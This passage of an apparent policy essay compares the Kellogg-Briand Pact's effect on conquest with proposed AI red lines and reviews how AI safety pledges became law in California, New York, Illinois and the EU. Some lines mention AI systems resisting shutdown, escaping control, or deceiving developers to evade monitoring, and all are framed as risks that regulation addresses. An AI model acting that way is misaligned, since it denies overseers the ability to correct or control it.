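Governments also qualified their promises in diplomatic notes and statements outside the treaty text. Kellogg assured them that the pact left every nation free to defend itself, and that each nation alone could decide when it needed to. Britain claimed freedom of action in unnamed regions that it considered vital to its safety. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1, but its foreign relations committee recorded that self-defence included the Monroe Doctrine, the US policy of opposing European interference in the Americas. A contemporary writer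 in the Virginia Quarterly Review called it "preposterous" to claim that the pact was an unqualified renunciation of war. Almost any government can describe its war as self-defence, so each party could interpret the prohibition for itself.

Their motives were mixed too. Briand first proposed a pact only between France and the United States. Kellogg feared this would amount to an alliance, so he invited other countries to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* attributes the result to "cynical political calculations". In *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), the historian Peter Jackson gives a more favorable account of French motives. He argues that by then France had stopped seeking a traditional alliance and wanted to bind Germany into a web of legal commitments.

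Even the campaigners for the pact disagreed about enforcement, according to the historian Stephen Wertheim in the same roundtable. James Shotwell, a historian, saw the pact as a step towards laws that states would back with force. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer who had campaigned to outlaw war for a decade, thought that using force would defeat the purpose.

### Eleven years to a world war

Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. It called the invasion self-defence and never declared war. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, rejected Japan's account, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The League imposed economic sanctions that excluded oil, then lifted them the following year, after Italy had won. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, eleven years after signing the pact in Paris.

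All three aggressors were among the original 15 signatories. Hathaway and Shapiro concede in Gulf News that every nation in the pact except Ireland was soon at war. That is true of the original 15, but Sweden and Switzerland, which joined later, stayed neutral. The Christian Century's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* reports that observers have considered the pact a failure almost since it was signed.

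On this evidence, the cheap-talk objection looks correct. Japan, Italy and Germany gave up nothing by signing, and each broke the pact when it saw something to gain. They invaded other countries openly, and for years the other parties did too little to stop them.

### How the pact could have ended conquest

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Shapiro accept that the pact failed to prevent the Second World War but argue that it changed what a state could gain by winning a war.

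Before 1928, according to an article in Gulf News, international law allowed a state to go to war if it claimed that another had wronged it. If it won, it became the lawful ruler of whatever land it took, however flimsy the original complaint. It followed that a treaty signed under threat of invasion was valid, a neutral country could not impose sanctions on only one side, and no leader committed a crime merely by starting a war. These rules made little sense once war was illegal, but governments took until 1945 to replace them.

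The first change came in January 1932, when Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, told China and Japan that the United States did "not intend to recognize any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about in breach of the pact. *The False Dawn of International Law*, in War on the Rocks, notes that Levinson helped shape this policy, which became known as the Stimson doctrine. The League soon adopted it. Under the doctrine, a conqueror might hold a province but could not easily sell its resources abroad or even get its mail delivered.

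The law of neutrality changed next. In 1940 Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law in England, toured the United States arguing that neutral countries no longer had to treat an aggressor and its victim alike. Robert Jackson, the attorney general, used Lauterpacht's argument in a speech in Havana in 1941 to defend American military aid to Britain. That August the United States and Britain declared in the Atlantic Charter that they sought no territory. The wartime allies endorsed the charter's principles in 1942, and in 1945 the UN Charter prohibited the threat or use of force against any state's territory or independence.

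The Allies prosecuted German leaders at Nuremberg for crimes against peace, which meant planning and waging aggressive war. Defence lawyers objected that no law made this a crime in 1939. In reply, the judges relied heavily on the pact, although it has no provision for punishing individuals.

Hathaway and Shapiro also try to show that states' behaviour changed. With 18 law students, they compiled records of more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014, building on data from the Correlates of War project. According to the project's *Territorial Change (v6)*, the data cover peaceful as well as violent changes, provided at least one recognised state was involved. Hathaway and Shapiro's count of conquests includes only transfers that took place during a military conflict or under some lesser degree of force.

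| Period | Conquests per year | Land taken per year | Average state's yearly risk of losing land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 km² | 1.33% |
| 1929–1948 | Slightly fewer | Slightly less | Not reported in their summaries |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 km² | 0.17% |

At a risk of 1.33 per cent, an average state could expect to lose land about once in 75 years, compared with about once in 600 years at 0.17 per cent. The number of conquests fell by almost 80 per cent. This is the more cautious measure, because the number of states more than tripled after the war, which would have lowered the risk to each state even if conquests had stayed as common.

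The middle period is awkward for Hathaway and Shapiro because conquest hardly declined in the twenty years after the pact. They point out that nearly all of those conquests failed to last. The Allies gave Manchuria back to China and freed Ethiopia, although Japan and Italy had taken them before the world war began in Europe. In Hathaway and Shapiro's view, the Allies used 1928 as the dividing line between land a conqueror could keep and land it had to return. The main exception was the Soviet Union, which insisted on keeping several of its gains.

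### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro call the Stimson doctrine an example of outcasting, which means enforcing a rule by shutting the violator out of the benefits of cooperation. Other states refuse to trade with the violator, recognise its gains or let it take part in institutions it values. They don't have to invade it or arrest its leaders.

Suppose a conquered province costs 5 a year to occupy and yields oil worth 10, so the conqueror makes a profit of 5. If most countries refuse to buy the oil and smugglers pay only 4 for it, the conqueror loses 1 a year. But if one large country ignores the boycott and the oil sells for 8, the conqueror makes a profit of 3. How well outcasting works therefore depends on how many states join in and whether the violator can manage without them.

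After Russia invaded Ukraine, other states imposed economic sanctions, and the Council of Europe expelled Russia. Russia had already lost its place in the G8 in 2014 over Crimea. Hathaway gives these as examples of outcasting in an interview with Gultasli, *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, but admits that outcasting is very difficult to use against a hegemon or a major economic power. Hathaway and Patrick (2025) add in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* that China has bought oil and gas from countries under sanctions.

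Parties to a treaty can exclude a violator from the benefits of cooperation even if the treaty lists no penalties, but they have to be willing to do it, and in the 1930s most weren't willing enough. Despite the Stimson doctrine, Japan kept Manchuria for 14 years and lost it only when it was defeated in World War II.

### Doubts about the date

Critics who accept that conquest declined still question whether the pact caused the decline. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in Humanity, the historian Nicholas Mulder examines how conquest varied within Hathaway and Shapiro's first period. Empires took about 6 million square kilometres in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. Conquest then fell steeply, returning to the level of the 1820s by the 1920s. The period's average of 295,486 square kilometres a year amounts to about 33 million in total, so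 roughly two thirds of that land changed hands between 1870 and 1900. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much conquest was occurring when governments signed the pact.

Mulder also finds that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921. Between then and April 1928, he counts 17 transfers and four exchanges of territory, only two of them by force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef in the Pacific, and Lithuania seized the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, together about 2,850 square kilometres. He thinks the League has at least as good a claim as the pact to have ended lawful conquest, because its members had promised in 1919 to respect one another's territory. But seven years of little conquest after an exhausting war are weak evidence of a lasting change, and conquest resumed in the 1930s under both the League and the pact.

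Other scholars date the change later than 1928, and a 2017 blog post by Pezeshk collects several of their objections. Tanisha Fazal, who studies how whole states disappear, thinks 1945 is a better starting point. Mark Zacher held that states began to accept the norm against taking territory when they adopted the UN Charter. Both give norms an important role, but the Charter also came with a Security Council that could order sanctions or military action, and with American support that the League had lacked. If the change dates from 1945, it is harder to attribute it to a promise without enforcement.

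The claim that the Allies reversed conquests back to 1928 also needs qualifying, because at least in Asia they were punishing an enemy as well as applying a rule. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the United States, Britain and China promised to take from Japan not only Manchuria but also Taiwan, which it had acquired in 1895, and the Pacific islands it had seized since 1914. They also promised eventual independence to Korea, which Japan had annexed in 1910.

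### Other causes

The political scientist Stephen Walt wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2017 that there was still no reason to think the pact had accomplished anything. He and other critics point to several developments after 1945 that could have reduced conquest without the pact. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers much more dangerous. American troops and alliances protected many countries that their neighbours might have attacked. Trade let states get resources without occupying the land they came from. Decolonisation broke up the empires responsible for much of the earlier conquest, and nationalism made foreign occupation harder to sustain.

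Hathaway and Shapiro don't deny that these causes mattered, but they reply in Gulf News that such explanations take the pact's central idea for granted, because countries use nuclear weapons to deter aggression, and trade instead of annexing land, in a world where conquests no longer last. Pezeshk notes that this makes the pact's influence indirect, and that a fall in the number of conquests is not evidence of how governments came to think about war. He wanted to see whether officials had changed how they discussed territory as a reason to fight.

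They have a better reply to the claim that conquest simply stopped being profitable. If that were the only reason conquest declined, they write in the roundtable, governments would have been puzzled when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Instead, governments were outraged, called the annexation illegal and imposed sanctions. This shows that they had come to see conquest as wrong, though they could have learned this from the UN Charter without the pact.

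The political scientist John Mueller argues in the roundtable that the First World War had already turned people in developed countries against war. He says the pact wrote down an existing norm, and that the world would have turned out much the same if nobody had signed. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that something can be a cause even if another cause would have produced the same result. If two separate fires burn down a house, each helps to explain the damage.

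That may be a fair point about causation, but a government deciding whether to sign a red line wants to know what would happen without the promise. Hathaway and Shapiro concede that states would very likely have restricted war some other way later, so the pact may mostly have made the change happen sooner.

They make a stronger claim about the short term, that without the pact Stimson would have had no reason to reject Japan's conquest. This is plausible, since he cited the pact by name. But in 1915 Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan had refused to recognise any agreement between Japan and China that damaged American treaty rights or China's territorial integrity. The pact gave Stimson a broader and more convincing reason that most other governments shared.

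The signatories' interests may also explain a good deal. Mulder sees the pact as a conservative move by countries that already had the land they wanted, which resembles the selection effect in research on treaties. Hathaway accepts much of this in her interview with Gultasli. She says that a state that has finished accumulating territory benefits from ending conquest, but that the Allies also believed in the rule they had just fought for. The rule still put the satisfied powers at some disadvantage, because it gave colonised peoples an argument against empire.

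### Conquest in smaller pieces

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) questions how much conquest declined. He counted attempts as well as successes, whereas a list of territorial transfers omits wars in which the attacker kept no land. Attempts to take entire countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier research had suggested.

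Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recently, states have tended to seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war over it, a strategy known as a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. In a newer book, Altman extends this research to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College.

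Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war more than they avoid changing borders by force. He sees the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause. Hathaway and Shapiro argue the reverse, that states fight less because they can no longer keep what they win. Altman writes that most of the evidence that a norm suppressed conquest "withers" under his newer data.

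The findings are partly compatible. Hathaway and Shapiro also found that the average area seized each year fell by about 95 per cent, and small seizures do much less harm than the conquest of whole countries. Wertheim had pointed out that the pact prohibits war and never mentions conquest, so a decline in war would be closer to what its signatories promised. But Altman's account does not establish whether states avoid war because they accept the rule or because they fear the fighting.

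### Ukraine and Venezuela

In 2017 Hathaway and Shapiro treated Russia's seizure of Crimea as an exception that showed how rare conquest had become. They calculated that before 1928 states had taken territory equal to 11 Crimeas a year. In 2019 Mueller called Crimea an apparent one-off and thought Hathaway and Shapiro's worries about the future were overwrought. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was much harder for either side to treat as an exception.

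Hathaway and Shapiro have since become more pessimistic. Their essay *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) warns that President Trump's threats to take territory could help destroy the rule the pact established. Hathaway and Patrick list Greenland and the Panama Canal among the places he would not rule out taking by force. In August 2025 they also feared a settlement that left Russia in control of much of the land it had occupied.

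On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife (Hofer, *What Trump's Intervention in Venezuela reveals about International Law*, 2026). Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country until it could arrange a transition (Fortune, 2026). In an essay reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Hathaway rejects any claim of self-defence because drug trafficking is not an armed attack. The United States did not annex Venezuela, so this was not conquest in the old sense, but it was not a peaceful way to settle a dispute either.

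Hathaway told Gultasli that other governments had responded much more forcefully to Russia than to the United States, partly because they feared American tariffs. She thinks the weak response to the United States was especially damaging because the country had helped write the rules. If violations continue and governments stop believing that the rules matter, she expects a "reverse norm cascade", in which states follow one another in abandoning a norm.

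American power can also explain the same events. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* holds that American security commitments have maintained the ban on annexation and are now in danger. On this view, the rule has always been enforced since 1945. Fazal gives the norm more weight, but in an essay extracted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she warns that other powers will be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if governments recognise the transfer.

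Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, is less alarmed. He estimates that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 per cent have an active dispute that has involved military threats or force in the past two decades. Both sides have reasons to leave long-settled borders alone, such as trade and clarity about whose laws apply. But he acknowledges that powerful, ambitious states could still disrupt this order, and notes that the United States itself recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019.

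These events can't yet settle what caused the long decline in conquest. If the United States stops defending borders and most states still leave their neighbours alone, American power will look less important than the critics think. If conquest becomes common again, that would count against the idea that the prohibition had come to restrain states on its own. Most borders have held so far, but the test has only recently begun.

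### What an AI red line would need

The pact did not restrain the states most inclined to break it, but it gave other states a rule they could use later, when they had the power and the will to enforce it. Stimson used it to refuse recognition, Jackson to defend aid to Britain, and the judges at Nuremberg to answer the complaint that they were inventing a crime. Even this modest version of Hathaway and Shapiro's case matters for AI, because it means that a red line can still be useful after one or more breaches. But the pact had three advantages that an AI red line might lack.

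One was time, as fourteen years passed between the invasion of Manchuria and the signing of the UN Charter. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that fulfilling the pact's promise took a second world war and 70 million lives. Still, governments could fail at first and enforce the rule afterwards. The same is true of social scoring, since a country that introduces it can still abolish it ten years later. But governments might not get a second chance if a developer lost control of an AI system that could stop people from shutting it down.

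The pact also needed states willing to attach consequences to a breach. Governments could apply something like the Stimson doctrine to AI by refusing to buy or license any model whose developer had crossed an agreed line. The scientists who met in Beijing made a similar proposal, to tie market access to an international audit. But the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, the two countries hardest for others to exclude. Many governments and companies rely on American models and chips, and governments that didn't criticise Washington over Venezuela for fear of tariffs might be just as cautious about AI.

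Finally, other states could see the breach and undo it. Japan couldn't hide its troops in Manchuria, and the territory could still be returned in 1945. Few breaches of AI red lines would be both visible and reversible. A government that let software launch its nuclear weapons could reverse the decision the next day, but other countries probably wouldn't know about the decision. A developer that published a model able to help people build biological weapons would be easy to identify, but it couldn't recall the copies. Secret work on self-improving systems might be hard to detect and also hard to undo, because researchers can't forget what they have learned and rivals may already have copied it.

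Altman's research suggests another difficulty, since states learned to take pieces of land too small to be worth a war, and developers could treat a red line the same way. A company might let its systems run a tenth of its research without human approval, then a fifth, then half, and no single step would be serious enough for other countries to start a boycott. If the text named a specific limit, other countries could more easily object to the first step over it, as long as somebody outside the company could measure how far the company had gone.

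## How international pledges become domestic law

Outsiders could measure how far a company had automated its research if a court or regulator could demand the figures. No international body has that power over AI developers, but national and state governments do, and several have begun to write developers' own pledges into law. Lawyers call this conversion of a nonbinding commitment into enforceable law "hardening". If hardening were reliable, a red line without inspectors or penalties might be worth signing even if few parties kept it at first.

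A pledge can become enforceable in several ways. A legislature can copy it into a statute, or a regulator can use it to judge whether a company has met a vaguer legal duty. A court or consumer agency can treat a broken public promise as deception. A government can also refuse to buy from companies that don't accept the pledge. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests using procurement this way to enforce shared risk thresholds based on the Seoul commitments. Procurement can also work against red lines, as when the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes.

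### From Seoul to enforceable frameworks

According to the UK government, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. This second promise was the closest they came to a red line. Four sets of rules now cover much of what the companies promised.

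| Rules | What is mandatory | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assessing and reducing severe risks; a framework for those who sign the code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it; reporting incidents | The emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
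| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | An office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | The emergency management agency and private auditors; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

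The EU's code of practice is an example of a regulator using a voluntary text as a standard. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to control "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. The code, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Developers that sign it promise to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act by other means and show the Commission how.

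California made the framework itself compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

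Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on those of California and New York. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar apart from the Illinois audits. California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

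A single $1 million penalty in California would hardly deter a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A lawsuit by California could still hurt the company by exposing internal documents or alarming customers, and it could involve several violations.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

None of the three state laws contains a red line. A developer must follow its own framework, but the law doesn't require it to stop at a given threshold unless the framework promises that. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but later revisions removed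 it. The promise made in Seoul not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no general equivalent in state law. The EU's code does contain one, although each company still defines its own levels of risk.

SB 53 still lets someone outside a company judge its compliance, although it does not make the company's vague promises any clearer. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as its framework under the Act, California's attorney general could have asked a court whether the company halted work on Astra as it had promised. A judge, rather than OpenAI's leaders, would then have decided what "halt" meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Act by releasing an earlier model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

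Companies can respond by promising less. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It therefore probably broke no Californian rule when it dropped its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026. SB 53 also lets a company change its compliance framework at will and without advance notice, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

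Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Late amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under that category. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These limits matter because the state learns about most incidents from developers.

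### Did Seoul cause these laws?

The demand for a Californian law came before the Seoul summit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023. SB 53 does not mention Seoul. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the bill to SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of an expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. Even the requirement to disclose thresholds, the part most like the Seoul text, entered the bill through amendments based on that report.

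But companies' pledges did influence the bill. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, presented it as codifying commitments the largest developers had already made. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener likewise pointed to voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those might include the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 as well as the ones from Seoul.

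The pledges probably made the law easier to pass, because companies could hardly claim that publishing a framework was impossible when they had already done it. The pledges may also have limited what the law required. California's governor vetoed a bill that went well beyond what developers had promised and signed one that mostly kept to those promises. This looks like the selection effect in research on treaties, since the promises most likely to become law are the ones companies find easiest to keep.

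The link between Seoul and the EU's code seems closer. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Act's legal duty to control risks had other origins. But the Act requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it helps to draw up codes of practice, and the code later included Seoul's combination of frameworks, thresholds and a promise not to proceed. The code's method for meeting the legal duty therefore probably owes something to Seoul.

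At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but that promise has fared worse. The three state laws let each company set its own capability thresholds, so developers can lawfully stop at different points or not stop at all.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can become liable for breaking a promise even if no legislature has written that promise into law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

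The FTC used this power to make privacy policies enforceable. In the late 1990s the United States had no general law on online privacy, but many websites published policies promising to protect their users' data. The FTC began to treat breaches of these policies as deception. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the resulting settlements came to work much like a body of law. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 without paying a fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated that settlement.

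AI red lines fit this approach less well. Somebody who pays for a chatbot to draft emails probably didn't choose it for its refusal to help with biological weapons, so the FTC could struggle to show that the promise affected customers' choices. SB 53 avoids this difficulty. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework, even if no customer relied on them. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

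Rules against deception work best against a company that secretly breaks a promise it still advertises, but they do little about one that openly withdraws its promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

Some bans on uses of AI have become law in the EU. UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021 rejects AI for social scoring and mass surveillance in one sentence, without exceptions. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is much longer because it has to settle questions UNESCO left open.

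The EU's AI Act bans scoring people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. A city would probably break this rule if it cut somebody's housing benefit because of a low score based on parking offences, but a bank probably would not break it by refusing a loan to an applicant who had missed earlier repayments.

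On surveillance, Article 5 bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of trafficking or abduction, respond to terrorist threats or imminent threats to life, or look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, and the Act doesn't cover national security. A government could therefore do a good deal that many people would call mass surveillance without breaking Article 5.

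Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines of this kind create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires restrictions on practices that aren't lawful, necessary and proportionate. On this argument, campaigners can invoke existing treaties while they wait for an AI agreement. But a red line is supposed to hold even when the reasons for a practice are good enough to pass a test of necessity and proportionality. With its exceptions, Article 5 looks more like the result of such a test than like UNESCO's sentence.

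UNESCO's recommendation can't have prompted the EU to propose these bans, because the Commission published its first draft of the Act on 21 April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation. That draft restricted social scoring and live facial recognition, and an EU expert group had called for a ban on mass scoring in 2019. The Act's recital on social scoring refers to discrimination and human dignity, not to UNESCO. Negotiators later extended the social scoring ban from public authorities to companies, and UNESCO's broader wording may have helped those who wanted this. But it is more likely that both texts responded to the same political demand.

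New bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July, describes the amending law that introduced them. Public anger in early 2026 over sexualised images of real people that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok seems a more likely cause than any international declaration.

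Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but many member states were late in choosing those authorities, and no fine appears to have been made public. An early dispute concerned Hungary, which in March 2025 let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. Critics called this a breach of Article 5, but that may depend on whether comparing photographs soon after they are taken counts as "live" recognition.

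European regulators have done more with older laws. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands used data protection law to fine Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of images of faces from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and says these rules don't apply to it. France fined it again in 2023 for not complying with the original order. Even a prohibition with large penalties is hard to enforce against a company that has little to lose in the country imposing them.

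### The declaration on human cloning

The UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits with establishing "a crucial global norm", followed a failed attempt to negotiate a binding treaty. France and Germany had proposed the treaty in 2001 to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Hardly any government defended that practice, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and others wanted to allow. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

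What states did next had little to do with how they had voted.

| Country | Vote in 2005 | What its law did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Congress passed no federal ban on either kind of cloning |
| Australia | For | Parliament legalised cloning for research in 2006 and kept its ban on reproductive cloning |
| United Kingdom | Against | Kept licensing research and kept its 2001 ban on reproductive cloning |
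| China | Against | Made it a crime in 2021 to implant cloned human embryos |

In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by announcing that he had created the first gene-edited babies. China's criminal law followed that scandal much more closely than it followed the declaration. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but the norm against doing so was already strong. UNESCO's members had rejected reproductive cloning in 1997, and many countries had banned it before 2005. The procedure would also be dangerous, and there is little demand for it.

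The main lesson for drafting an AI agreement is that combining a widely accepted limit with a disputed one can break the consensus. Governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, but lost that agreement when some of them tied the ban to one on cloning for research. An AI text that combined human control of nuclear launches with broad limits on military AI could divide states in the same way.

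### What national laws can't reach

Critics can accept these examples and still doubt that signing a red line leads to enforcement. Pledges seem to become law mainly where a government already wanted one. The EU had proposed its bans before UNESCO adopted its text, and many states outside the EU that adopted the text have passed nothing comparable. The states where a red line would change the most may therefore be the least likely to enact it.

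A later government can also undo the conversion of a pledge into law. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and Congress has been debating how far to override state rules. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in California and New York might better withstand a federal challenge. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes those two states' laws and Illinois's as together forming essentially a national framework. Congress can legally override three similar laws as easily as one, but it is politically harder to complain about a patchwork of conflicting rules when the states have copied one another.

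California's SB 53 makes some exceptions for the federal government even without federal preemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. SB 53 would have given Anthropic little help in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The hardest problem is that no domestic law binds a rival state. Californian legislators cannot regulate a Chinese military laboratory, and the US government could learn little from a Chinese law unless it could see whether China enforced it. An American developer that follows its own framework may still fear a foreign competitor that has none.

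Defenders can reply that a handful of jurisdictions cover most of the major developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells its models in Europe, and legislators quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer that doesn't want to lose those customers has a reason to comply, wherever it is based. This incentive is weaker for models that anybody can download, because the developer may have no local business to fine.

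In the assurance game, such laws could give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each more reason to believe that the others will keep their promises. But that assurance covers only what each company has promised. Shared thresholds at which every company had to stop would be far more reassuring than a duty on each company to follow a document it wrote itself.

The lawmakers who turned earlier voluntary promises into the three state laws seem to recognise this. In September 2026, after reports on the Hugging Face attack, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. They proposed a new voluntary agreement among the companies, with independent verification, as described in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI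 Safety Pact*.
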